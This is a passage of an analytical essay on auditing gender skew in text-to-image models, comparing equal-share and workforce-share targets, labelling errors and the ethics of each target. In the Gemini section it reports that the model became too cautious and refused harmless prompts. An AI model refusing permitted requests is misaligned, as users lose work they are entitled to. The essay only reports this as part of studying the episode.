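Women are 74% of teachers in the US figures that Gupta and Brown used, so for images of teachers the sizes of the two gaps must add up to at least 24 points. A model that draws 74% women has no real-world gap but a parity gap of 24 points, while one that draws 50% women has no parity gap but a real-world gap of −24. At 62%, the parity gap is 12 and the real-world gap is −12. Both gaps can be zero only for an occupation in which the real-world share of women is 50%.

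Allowing some tolerance helps only a little. If each auditor accepts a gap of up to 5 points, both can pass the same images only when r is between 40% and 60%. Of the 20 occupations in Gupta and Brown's audit, only scientists (48%) and cleaners (46%) fall in that range.

### When the auditors want opposite changes

Failing both audits is less awkward for a developer if both auditors want the same correction. Whether they do depends on where p lies. For teachers, there are three possibilities:

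- If women are fewer than 50% of the figures, both auditors want more women.
- If women are between 50% and 74%, the equal-share auditor wants fewer women and the workforce auditor wants more.
- If women are more than 74%, both want fewer.

In the middle range, each additional percentage point of women widens the parity gap by one point and narrows the real-world gap by one point. For an occupation with mostly male workers, the auditors disagree when p lies between r and 50%, and each additional point of women has the opposite effect on the two gaps.

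Gupta and Brown report enough detail to show where the auditors would agree and where they would conflict. They chose ten occupations historically held mostly by men and ten held mostly by women. The reference share of women ranges from 4% for mechanics and construction workers to 95% for preschool teachers. The table shows some of their results, each based on 100 images per model, and the changes each auditor would want.

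| Images | Women in images | Women in workforce | Parity gap (points) | Real-world gap (points) | Equal-share auditor wants | Workforce auditor wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 17% | 74% | 33 | −57 | More women | More women |
| Teachers, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 55% | 74% | 5 | −19 | Fewer women | More women |
| Pilots, three earlier versions | 12% to 20% | 9% | 30 to 38 | +3 to +11 | More women | Fewer women |
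| Pilots, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2% | 9% | 48 | −7 | More women | More women |
| Scientists, all four versions | 1% to 18% | 48% | 32 to 49 | −30 to −47 | More women | More women |
| Nurses, all four versions | 58% to 65% | 87% | 8 to 15 | −22 to −29 | Fewer women | More women |

Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of women among teachers in the generated images rose from 17% to 55%. Both auditors would welcome the rise up to 50%, but they would disagree about any increase beyond that. The newer model's share exceeds 50% by less than the margin of error.

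For pilots, the newest model moved the other way, falling to 2% women. Gupta and Brown call this a "notable regression", and the equal-share auditor would agree because the parity gap grew by at least 10 points. The workforce auditor's answer depends on which earlier version the new model is compared with. It is closer to the workforce share than a version that drew 20% women, which was 11 points too high. But it is further away than a version that drew 12%, which was only 3 points too high, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with 100 images.

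The choice of definition hardly matters for scientists, because the two targets, 50% and 48%, are only 2 points apart and every version is at least 30 points below both. This conclusion depends on using a broad job category for the 48% figure. If the reference were physicists, at about 20%, the auditors would disagree about results between 20% and 50%.

For nurses, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 65% women, SDXL 60%, Stable Diffusion 2.1 59% and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium 58%, all between the two targets. The newest version is therefore the best and the oldest the worst by the parity gap, and their order is the opposite by the real-world gap. This always happens when every model's share lies between one half and r, because the two gaps then add up to the same total for each model (here 37 points). With 100 images each, the differences between these models are too small to establish a real order.

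Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and found that 35% of the nurses it drew were men. They describe this as better than the 40% to 42% drawn by the three newer Stable Diffusion versions. That is true if the images should match the workforce, which is 13% male, but an auditor who wanted equal numbers of men and women would call it worse.

An auditor can separate the disputed part of a skew from the part that both definitions condemn. Let d be the distance from p to the nearest point in the range between one half and r. Then

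|p − 0.5| + |p − r| = |r − 0.5| + 2d

For teachers in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two gaps add up to 90 points and the targets are 24 points apart, so d is 33. Both auditors would support raising the share of women by 33 points, from 17% to 50%. For teachers in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, d is zero, so there is no change that both would support.

### How the choice affects model rankings

The conflict persists when auditors average the gaps over many occupations. In the next table, the mean parity gaps and mean signed real-world gaps come from Gupta and Brown, and the other figures are calculated from their results. The last two rows describe hypothetical models that each meet one target perfectly on the same 20 occupations.

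| Model | Mean parity gap (points) | Women in all images, minus 50 (points) | Mean signed real-world gap (points) | Mean absolute real-world gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 28.9 | −27.0 | −27.1 | At least 27.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 31.5 | −27.3 | −27.6 | At least 27.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 32.5 | −31.0 | −31.2 | At least 31.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 29.1 | −20.1 | −20.4 | At least 20.4 |
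| Exact match to the workforce | 31.0 | +0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split in every occupation | 0 | 0 | −0.35 | 31.0 |

A model that reproduced the US workforce exactly would have a mean parity gap of 31 points on this list of jobs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium both have smaller parity gaps, even though they differ from the workforce by 20 points or more on average. A low parity gap on this list is therefore no evidence that a model reflects the workforce.

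The newest version had a smaller real-world gap than the oldest because it improved on occupations that women have historically dominated, where the mean gap shrank from −41.1 to −26.0. In historically male occupations, the mean gap widened from about −13 to about −15.

Much of that progress leaves the parity gap unchanged. If a model moves from 35% women to 65% in an occupation where women are 80% of workers, the real-world gap shrinks from −45 to −15 points, but the parity gap stays at 15 points. Something like this happened in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which drew mostly women in seven of the ten historically female occupations, while earlier versions did so in two to four.

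The oldest and newest versions nearly tie on the parity gap only when an auditor both measures from an even split and ignores the direction of each gap. With signed gaps from an even split, the newest version leads by 6.9 points. It almost certainly leads on absolute gaps from the workforce too. Gupta and Brown report that nearly all the real-world gaps were negative, with mechanics and pilots the exceptions in some models, so few gaps cancel and the signed and absolute averages must be close in size.

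Both auditors can still agree on part of the ranking. The average of d over the 20 occupations is at least 9 points for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 12 or 13 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 14 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 16 for SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest version, therefore needs the least correction of the kind both would support, though they would disagree about what to do afterwards.

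Rankings also vary in audits with more measures. *INFELM* (2025) tested the distribution of gender and skin tone and how well images matched their prompts, and found that no model consistently did best on every measure.

### What signed and absolute averages hide

The average signed real-world gap has a weakness that is easy to miss. Because it is the average of p − r, it equals the average p minus the average r:

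mean(p − r) = mean(p) − mean(r)

The average doesn't depend on which reference share belongs to which occupation, so an auditor could swap the figures for nurses (87%) and mechanics (4%) without changing it.

The reference shares of women in Gupta and Brown's list average 50.35%. Every occupation has the same number of images, so the mean signed gap should equal the percentage of women in all of a model's images minus 50.35. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this is 29.9 − 50.35, or about −20.4, which matches the published figure, and the results for the other versions are within 0.3 points of theirs. The signed average therefore adds almost nothing to a count of women across all the images, even though it uses 20 labour statistics. A model that showed equal numbers of women and men in every job, from mechanics to preschool teachers, would also get a nearly perfect score.

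The same model would get a different result with a different list. On only the ten historically male occupations, where the references average 19.8%, a model that produced an even split for every occupation would have a mean signed gap of +30.2 points.

Gupta and Brown's small test of GPT Image 1 shows cancellation in real images. It used one prompt and 20 images for each of five occupations.

| Occupation | Women in workforce | Women in GPT Image 1 images | Parity gap (points) | Real-world gap (points) |
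|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 22% | 20% | 30 | −2 |
| Construction worker | 4% | 0% | 50 | −4 |
| Firefighter | 8% | 30% | 20 | +22 |
| Cleaner | 46% | 35% | 15 | −11 |
| Nurse | 87% | 65% | 15 | −22 |
| Mean, keeping signs | | | | −3.4 |
| Mean, ignoring signs | | | 26.0 | 12.2 |

The signed average looks close to the workforce mainly because an excess of women among firefighters offsets a shortage among nurses. For the same five jobs, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has a mean parity gap of 40 points and a mean absolute real-world gap of 20.2, so GPT Image 1 does better by either definition. For firefighters alone, the two definitions give conflicting results. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium drew no women, which is 8 points below the workforce but 50 points from an even split.

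These results are tentative. With 20 images per job, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points for most of the shares. Gupta and Brown also chose the five occupations after seeing which were most stereotyped in the Stable Diffusion images, which tends to make any model tested afterwards look better.

Lyu and colleagues used an absolute score to compare models and a signed score to describe individual prompts. The model score is the average of |m − f| / (m + f), where m and f are the numbers of men and women. This is twice the mean parity gap, so the hand-labelled scores of 0.752 for SDXL, 0.730 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.631 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 correspond to mean parity gaps of 37.6, 36.5 and 31.6 percentage points.

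Averaging signed scores across models can hide bias, because opposite leanings cancel out. For "writer", women made up about 5% of SDXL's images, 60% of Stable Diffusion 3's and 85% of Dreamlike's. The average signed score is 0.00, even though the models are 45, 10 and 35 points away from parity. On 40% of the prompts, at least two of the models leaned in opposite directions.

An auditor who publishes p and r for every occupation lets readers calculate signed and absolute averages for themselves.

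### How prompt wording changes both results

Changing the prompt's wording changes p and therefore both gaps. Gupta and Brown measured this effect as the standard deviation of the male share across their five prompt templates. The average deviation rose from 9.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and they conclude that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing.

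Gupta and Brown generated only 20 images per template, so some of that variation is chance. A rough calculation from the female shares suggests that chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 7 or 8 points in both models. Most of the older model's apparent sensitivity could therefore be noise, but the newer model's score is harder to explain that way. They reused the same 20 random starting points for every prompt, which may have reduced the noise.

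Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, found much larger effects with bigger samples. They asked six openly available models for portraits of five kinds of hospital worker, using the word "portrait" either alone or after "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". They generated 100 images for each combination, 15,000 in all, and labelled the gender of every figure by hand.

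Adding one word can change whether two auditors agree. The table compares some results for surgeons with Gupta and Brown's US reference share of 22% women.

| Model and prompt | Women in images | Parity gap (points) | Real-world gap (points) | Equal-share auditor wants | Workforce auditor wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1, "portrait" | 0% | 50 | −22 | More women | More women |
| FLUX.1-dev, "corporate portrait" | 33% | 17 | +11 | More women | Fewer women |
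| FLUX.1-dev, "portrait" | 83% | 33 | +61 | Fewer women | Fewer women |
| FLUX.1-dev, "beautiful portrait" | 95% | 45 | +73 | Fewer women | Fewer women |

The paramedics drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large show that the parity gap can stay the same when the gender split reverses. Women made up 21% of the figures when the prompt had no qualifier and 79% when it included "beautiful". The parity gap is 29 points in both cases, but the real-world gap changes by 58 points, whatever the true share of women among paramedics.

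Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that "corporate" favours men and "beautiful" favours women. Their counts support the second conclusion more consistently. "Corporate" raised the share of men among surgeons in FLUX.1-dev from 17% to 67%, but lowered it among hospital directors in HiDream-I1-dev from 72% to 25%. An auditor can't assume that a word will have the same effect in every model or job.

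Image models can draw different shares of women for words that mean nearly the same thing. In an early test of Stable Diffusion, *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) found 54.8% women for "a person" but 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 18.6% for "an individual". Balestri's audit found part of this pattern in much newer models. GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image both drew a higher share of women for "a person" than for "an individual" or "a human being", although their overall skews were in opposite directions. The two targets are nearly the same for these prompts, so an auditor's choice of noun can affect the result more than the choice of definition.

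Some generators use a language model to process the user's prompt together with built-in instructions, called a system prompt, that users don't see. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) found that these instructions can introduce assumptions about gender and other characteristics before the image model runs. Two products could therefore receive the same neutral request and pass different text to the same image model. An auditor who records only the user's prompt may be unable to explain a resulting difference in p.

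### How labelling errors change both results

Auditors rarely know the true p, only how many figures a person or program labelled as women. As Dong and Wang argue, a generated figure has only a perceived gender, so a labelling "error" here means a disagreement with human annotators or with the gender named in the prompt.

Let a_f be the proportion of women that a program labels correctly and a_m the proportion of men. Teo and colleagues show that the expected measured share is

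measured p = p × a_f + (1 − p) × (1 − a_m)

The first part counts women correctly labelled as women, and the second counts men mislabelled as women. Suppose the program mislabels 5% of each gender and 10% of the figures are actually women. It correctly labels 9.5% of all figures as women and wrongly labels another 4.5% as women, so the measured share is 14%.

That error reduces the parity gap from 40 points to 36. When both genders have the same error rate, mislabelling always pulls the measured share towards one half and makes a model look more balanced than it is. The effect on the real-world gap depends on r. If r is 10%, the gap changes from 0 to +4 points, so a perfect match appears to have too many women. If r is 16%, as for engineers, the gap shrinks from −6 to −2. If r is 12%, it changes from −2 to +2, so the workforce auditor would want fewer women in the images instead of more.

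Actual error rates are rarely equal. Lyu and colleagues found that all seven tools they tested mislabelled women more often than men. The next table applies the accuracy rates of four of these tools to an imaginary set of teachers that matches the US workforce exactly.

| Tool | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly | Measured share of women (true share 74%) | Parity gap (points) | Real-world gap (points) |
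|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 100% | 100% | 74.0% | 24.0 | 0 |
| CLIP | 97.5% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 17.4 | −6.6 |
| FairFace | 98.7% | 88.3% | 65.7% | 15.7 | −8.3 |
| MiVOLO | 98.8% | 81.4% | 60.6% | 10.6 | −13.4 |
| Face++ | 98.1% | 77.1% | 57.5% | 7.5 | −16.5 |

With perfect labels and a tolerance of 10 points, these images would pass the workforce audit and fail the equal-share audit. Using labels from Face++ instead would reverse both results.

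This matters for Gupta and Brown's results because they used DeepFace. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested DeepFace on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, treating the gender named in each prompt as the correct label. When the prompts specified only gender and race, DeepFace correctly classified 99.6% of the men but only 51.1% of the women from Stable Diffusion 2.1. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 100% and 76.5%.

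If the rates for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also applied to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the 55% of teachers labelled as women would imply a true share of about 72%. The parity gap would be 22 points instead of 5, and the real-world gap would be −2 points instead of −19. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium would then nearly match the workforce and clearly fail the equal-share test, the opposite of the published result.

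The error may not have been so large. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by hand and disagreed with DeepFace on two. At the error rates Doh and colleagues measured, Gupta and Brown should have found roughly 5 to 11 disagreements. DeepFace did worst on Black women, who probably make up a smaller share of Gupta and Brown's images than of Doh and colleagues' set, which had equal numbers of Asian, Black and White faces. Doh and colleagues also cropped the pictures to the face, which removed clothing and other clues. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found DeepFace 92.7% accurate on gender in 1,832 faces from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, though a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the errors fell mainly on women.

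All six models tested by Vandewiele and colleagues produced only women as nurses, whatever the qualifier. One of the six was SDXL, for which Gupta and Brown reported 40% male nurses. Mislabelling could explain some of that difference, but the teams also used different prompts, image sizes and generation settings. Someone would need to label Gupta and Brown's nurse images by hand to find out how much each factor contributed.

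An auditor who knows the error rates can reverse the formula:

corrected p = (measured p − (1 − a_m)) / (a_f + a_m − 1)

In the earlier example, this correction turns 14% back into 10%. Teo and colleagues tested the method on images that people had labelled by hand. One set of faces was 64.2% women, but a classifier that recognised 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men put the share at 53.2%. An equal-share auditor would have reported a parity gap of about 3 points instead of the true 14. The corrected share was 63.6%.

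The correction works only if the error rates apply to the images being audited. Teo and colleagues estimated the rates from photographs of real people and found that they carried over well to their generated faces. Doh and colleagues' results suggest that they won't always carry over. On faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace recognised 68.7% of women whose prompts called them "happy" but only 11.3% of those called "unhappy". If a model tends to draw smiling receptionists and stern judges, DeepFace could miss more of the women among the judges, and a single correction for all occupations would leave that error in place. Correcting also widens the margin of error. At the DeepFace rates for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a margin of 9.8 points would grow to 12.8.

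In Lyu and colleagues' tests, averages also hid errors on individual prompts. MiVOLO's overall bias scores were within 3% of the hand-labelled scores for all three models, but its estimates of the female share for individual prompts were off by an average of 4 to 10 points, depending on the model. FairFace was off by 3 to 5 points and CLIP-Prob by 22 to 26. A workforce audit needs accurate results for each prompt because it compares each occupation, such as teachers or pilots, with its own reference share. A tool that is accurate enough to rank models by their overall parity gap may therefore be too inaccurate for a workforce audit.

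Lyu and colleagues built their own tool, CLIP-Enhance, which uses separate programs to discard pictures with no clear face or several prominent people before CLIP assigns a gender. Its average error per prompt was 2 to 4 points, the lowest of any tool they tested. They designed it after studying the other tools' mistakes on the same 6,000 images, so it may be less accurate on images from other models. It also recognised 99.0% of men but only 92.4% of women, so in a mostly female job, a model whose images matched the workforce would still appear to draw too few women.

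## Whether generated images should show the world as it is

In the US workforce figures that Gupta and Brown used, women are 9% of pilots. Someone who wants generated images to match that share needs to give a reason, and so does someone who wants 50%. This dispute concerns generic prompts, such as "a photo of a pilot", which either a woman or a man would satisfy. A prompt for the crew of Apollo 11 refers to three specific people, all of them men, so a picture with a woman among them is wrong whatever the auditor thinks about fairness.

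### Prompts that fix the facts

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app failed to distinguish between these two kinds of prompt, about three weeks after Google added image generation to the app using its Imagen 2 model. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk were calling the company "woke" because the app misrepresented the race of historical figures. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives black Vikings and Asian Nazis as examples. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people.

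In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained the failure for Google. Google had tuned the app to show a range of people for generic requests, such as football players or someone walking a dog, partly because its users live all over the world. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became too cautious over time and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that a request for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should get an accurate response.

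The best-known complaints were about race. In the apology, Raghavan still defended variety for generic prompts, but he did not say what proportions Google had aimed for, and "a range of people" could mean 20% women as easily as 50%. The episode is therefore not evidence for or against drawing women as half of all pilots.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, tested for this kind of mistake. Each of the 756 entries in their benchmark names a group that took part in a historical event, and 156 concern gender. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to show the faces of representative members of each group, then repeated the prompts with an added instruction to diversify. They used FairFace to label the faces. The table gives DALL-E 3's gender results for one of the two instructions they tried.

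| Prompt | Majority gender correct | Genders present correct | Excess of genders shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.8% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| With diversity instruction | 81.3% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| With diversity instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 85.9% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

If only men took part in an event and the picture shows both men and women, it gets one of the two genders right and scores 50% in the third column. It also shows one extra gender out of a possible two, so its excess in the last column is 50%.

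The instruction reduced accuracy mostly by adding a second gender to groups that had only one. It hardly changed which gender was in the majority. Accuracy on that measure fell by 1.5 points, which is small compared with the errors in the benchmark itself. Two people who checked a sample of the historical labels judged only 88% of those for the majority gender to be correct. Stable Diffusion's accuracy on the genders present fell by about one point, but it was only 71.8% with plain prompts. DALL-E 3's accuracy on the racial groups present fell from 64.9% to 56.4%, about as much as its accuracy on the genders present.

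In the last row, a language model used Wikipedia passages to find who had taken part and added those facts to the prompt. DALL-E 3 then did better than with the plain prompt on all three measures. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from applying a diversity instruction without checking the facts, and developers can avoid it. This result supports aiming for accuracy when depicting historical groups, but the benchmark contains no generic prompts, so it can't show what share of pilots in generated images should be women.

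Some prompts fall between the two kinds. "A surgeon in Victorian London" names nobody, but nearly all such surgeons were men, and few people would want women in half of the pictures. Supporters of an even split then have to explain why pictures of a Victorian surgeon should match the workforce of the time but pictures of a surgeon today shouldn't match today's. They can reply that someone who specifies a period wants a reconstruction of it, while "a surgeon" doesn't mention any time or place. That reply has some force, but most people who type "a surgeon" probably have the present in mind.

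### Whether accuracy and variety must conflict

Huang and colleagues tried to separate requests that call for facts from requests that call for fairness. They collected 19 US statistics broken down by gender and race, such as unemployment and life expectancy. In their "objective" prompts, they ask for a person representing the highest or lowest value of a statistic. In their "subjective" prompts, they describe a situation, such as a portrait of someone likely to shoplift in a supermarket. They want varied images for these prompts because they hold that nobody should apply a fact about a group to every individual in it.

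They then proved that the two aims conflict. An image for an objective prompt is correct if the figure belongs to the group with the highest or lowest value. They measured variety by entropy, which is highest, at 1 bit, for an even split between two genders. If a proportion a of the images is correct, then

entropy ≤ −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

A model that is always correct has an entropy of 0 bits, one that is correct 90% of the time can have at most 0.47 bits, and only one that is correct half the time can reach 1 bit.

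The proof is valid, but the conflict follows from a strict definition of correctness that differs from the real-world definition. Suppose men have the higher unemployment rate and make up 60% of unemployed people. A model would have to draw only men to score 100% for factuality. A model that drew 60% men would match the population exactly and have an entropy of 0.97 bits, nearly the maximum, but would score only 60%. Matching real proportions reduces variety only slightly when r is near one half. It reduces variety much more for pilots, because a workforce with 9% women has an entropy of 0.44 bits.

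The image results do not favour either definition. On gender, the factuality scores of Midjourney, DALL-E 3, SDXL-Turbo and Flux 1.1 Pro ranged from 49% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Their fairness scores on the subjective prompts ranged from 92 to 99 out of 100, but these do not show that the models drew equal shares of men and women. A model gets full marks if it draws the same gender mix for the "highest" and "lowest" prompts, so one that drew only men for both would score 100 despite a parity gap of 50 points. The high scores probably mean that the models largely ignored the statistic in the prompt.

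### The argument for real-world shares

The argument that generated images should match the workforce depends on three assumptions: that people learn about the world from images, that what they learn should be true, and that workforce figures are the relevant facts.

Writing about language systems, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish in *Truthful AI* between a truthful system, which states only what is true, and an honest one, which states only what it believes. Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026), in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions*, apply these terms to images and add a third, fairness. Truthful images match the outside world, honest ones match what the model absorbed from its training data, and fair ones meet a moral standard that may differ from both. These roughly correspond to the real-world, training-data and equal-share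 definitions. Evans and colleagues warn that an honest system can repeat a falsehood it has come to believe. Similarly, an image model that faithfully copies skewed data can misrepresent the world.

Critics can object that a picture of a male judge can't be untruthful because it doesn't state anything about judges in general. An auditor can reply that a thousand such pictures can mislead people even though none of them is false. Evans and colleagues agree that a system that misleads people with true statements is not "broadly" truthful, but they consider this broad sense too vague to enforce and build their own standard around false statements. An auditor who relies on the broad sense has to explain how many pictures create a misleading impression, and for which viewers.

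Others may accept that images can mislead but deny that accuracy matters most. A teacher making a careers poster, for example, doesn't want a sample of the workforce. Those who want images to match real-world gender shares can answer that the teacher can ask for particular people, and that the default should serve users who express no preference. This answer assumes that such users want information about the present, which the two sides also dispute.

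The most serious objection to matching images to workforce figures is that the figures reflect past and present exclusion, and that images which repeat them help sustain it. Defenders reply that showing a fact doesn't endorse it. Someone who sees that nearly all pilots are men may ask why, while images with equal numbers of men and women could lead viewers to think the problem has gone away. Both sides are predicting how images affect viewers, so evidence of those effects could help decide between them.

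### The argument for equal shares

Supporters of an even split argue that a prompt that doesn't specify gender gives no reason to favour either one. They also argue that favouring one gender does harm and that equal shares are the way to prevent it.

The obvious objection to the starting point is that the word "pilot" does provide a reason to draw more men, because most pilots are men. Supporters can answer with the principle that Huang and colleagues apply to their subjective prompts. A fact about pilots as a group isn't a fact about the pilot in the picture, so assuming that an unknown pilot is a man is stereotyping. But the pilot in a generated picture doesn't exist, so there is no one to misjudge. A model that matched the workforce would also draw some women, while someone who applied the stereotype every time would draw none. Under this principle, it is clearly wrong for a model never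 to draw a female pilot, but it is much less clear that drawing them 9% of the time is wrong.

The claim about harm usually refers to representational harm, which a group suffers through the way others depict it. In their survey of bias research, Wan and colleagues contrast this with allocational harm, which involves the distribution of goods and opportunities. They write that biased images can reinforce stereotypes, lead to under-representation and erase marginalised groups, and they urge researchers to base definitions of bias on such harms.

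Critics of an even split can ask how images that match the workforce under-represent anybody. Supporters can reply that even an accurate picture can discourage people. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, cite research on "stereotype threat", in which awareness of a negative stereotype about a group makes its members perform worse. They also cite evidence that seeing women in science and engineering can encourage girls to enter those fields.

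Even if generated images have the same effects, it doesn't follow that women should be half of the people shown. Girls might need to see some female pilots, but 30% might do as much good as 50%. Supporters of equal numbers can reply that any lower share would be arbitrary and would leave men as the default. That argument is based on equal treatment rather than harm, and is unlikely to persuade someone who doesn't already value equal visibility.

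### Taking differences at face value

People disagree about workforce figures partly because they disagree about why the figures look as they do. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) analyse this disagreement for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as college admissions. They distinguish the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's ability (the "construct space"), from what a college can observe, such as test scores (the "observed space"). Because nobody can observe the construct space directly, a claim of fairness rests on an assumption about how the two spaces are related.

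Friedler and colleagues use "what you see is what you get" for the assumption that observations closely match the underlying qualities. Someone who instead suspects structural bias thinks society distorts the observations more between groups than within them. People with this worldview often also assume that "we're all equal", meaning that the underlying qualities are distributed nearly the same way in each group. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which groups may differ but decision makers should treat them as equal because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control.

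These assumptions call for different procedures. If test scores reflect ability, a college acts fairly by treating applicants with similar scores alike. If the groups are equal in ability, the college avoids discrimination by giving them similar results overall. Either procedure can be unfair if the other assumption is true. For example, a college that equalises results between groups that differ in ability discriminates against the more able group.

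Data alone can't settle which assumption is right. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of police who arrest members of one group more often than another for the same crimes. Arrest records then overstate that group's rate of reoffending, but researchers usually can't tell by how much because they can't measure the true rate. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises Friedler and colleagues for defining structural bias as a distortion of something unknowable. The criticism limits what anyone can prove with their framework, but it does less to weaken their main recommendation that researchers state their assumptions openly.

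This contrast helps explain the two targets for images. Someone who thinks the 9% share of women among pilots reflects interest and ability has little reason to object when a model reproduces it. Someone who attributes that share to discrimination and discouragement may not want a model to repeat it.

But neither view determines the target. A person can be sure that discrimination has reduced the number of female pilots without knowing that a just society would have exactly 50%. Friedler and colleagues also wrote about decisions that give people something or withhold it, whereas generating a picture of a pilot doesn't give or deny anyone a job. A critic of the airlines might want pictures to show the workforce as it is, so that people notice the imbalance. Someone who thinks the workforce is fair might still prefer an even split as a neutral default. Auditors who want to derive a target from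 their view of society therefore also need a view of what generic images are for, such as informing people about the present or showing them what is possible.

### The argument for deliberate over-representation

Some people argue for going beyond an even split, so that the group in the minority at work becomes the majority in the images. Richter and colleagues give the example of a request for ten pictures of CEOs. By their figures, a developer who follows the statistics would show one woman, a developer who wants equal numbers would show five, and a developer who practises affirmative action might show ten.

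They cite two philosophical defences of affirmative action. Judith Jarvis Thomson defends it as compensation for exclusion from jobs, and Thomas Nagel as a contribution to the common good that does no injustice. Thomson's defence is hard to apply to images, because a picture of an invented female pilot, unlike a job, gives nothing to a woman whom an airline turned away. Defenders could reply that women in general gain from greater visibility, but the argument would then depend on the effects of the pictures, as Nagel's does.

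Friedrich and colleagues made a cautious version of that argument, suggesting that temporary over-representation, for example in advertisements, could raise awareness of discrimination. But neither defence comes with evidence that showing 80% women does more good than showing 50%, and "temporary" is meaningless unless someone says what would end the policy. A developer could set an end date or condition in advance, but would still need evidence to choose the proportion.

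Another objection is that people may resent the attempt. Richter and colleagues warn that companies could deepen social divisions by trying to educate their users, and they cite Gemini as an example. The example supports the warning only weakly, because the pictures that caused the outcry, such as those of Asian Nazis, were historically false. People who objected to them may not mind if seven out of ten generated CEOs are women.

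### What skewed images do to beliefs

All three arguments are stronger if images change what people think. Kay and colleagues found that viewing search results once moved people's estimates slightly towards what the images showed, and three later studies also found effects.

In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault and colleagues compared people who looked up occupations in Google Images with people who used Google News. They preregistered the experiment, and 423 people in the United States completed it. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Each participant rated the gender they associated with each of 22 occupations, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

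The image group's associations were 0.06 stronger than those of both the text group and the control group, a difference of only 3% of the scale's length. The text and control groups did not differ significantly. Afterwards, participants took an implicit association test on gender, science and the liberal arts. The image group's bias was 0.11 stronger than the control group's on the test's scale, and it was still stronger three days later. But the immediate difference between the image and text groups, 0.05, was not statistically significant, and the researchers describe the implicit results only as suggestive.

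The experiment shows that looking at pictures strengthens the link people make between gender and jobs, but this doesn't support either target over the other. On the study's scale, zero means an equal association with women and men, and counts as no bias. Someone who comes to associate firefighting more strongly with men has moved away from zero, yet may have a more accurate idea of who fights fires. A separate part of the study compared Google Images with US labour data. Across 685 occupations, the average share of men was 57.5% in the images and about 54% in the labour data, so the images also miss the target of matching the workforce.

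In their second study, AlDahoul and colleagues varied the gender balance of generated images. Participants saw six pictures of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors. Some saw only men, generated by SDXL. Others saw three men and three women, generated by a version of SDXL that the researchers had adjusted to produce equal shares of men and women. Participants then estimated the percentage of men in that profession in the United States. Another 135 people gave estimates without seeing any pictures.

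The all-male pictures raised the estimates above those of people who saw no pictures, and the balanced ones lowered them. Telling participants that an artist, rather than AI, had made the pictures made no significant difference. AlDahoul and colleagues planned the study to detect a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5). They report the direction and significance of the changes in the text but give the sizes only in a chart.

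They call a lower estimate of men less biased. Someone who cares about accuracy would agree only where viewers had started with an estimate that was too high. The study also had no set of pictures that matched the workforce, so it can't show whether real-world or equal shares would leave people better informed. The equation that Kay and colleagues fitted implies that people would put women's share of pilots roughly 3 points higher after seeing pictures in which 50% of pilots were women instead of 9%.

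Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured choices rather than estimates. They showed 100 people photographs of six faces, a woman and a man from each of three racial groups, and asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. The participants then saw pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of whom were white men. They saw these pictures three at a time for 1.5 seconds, then made the same kind of choice again.

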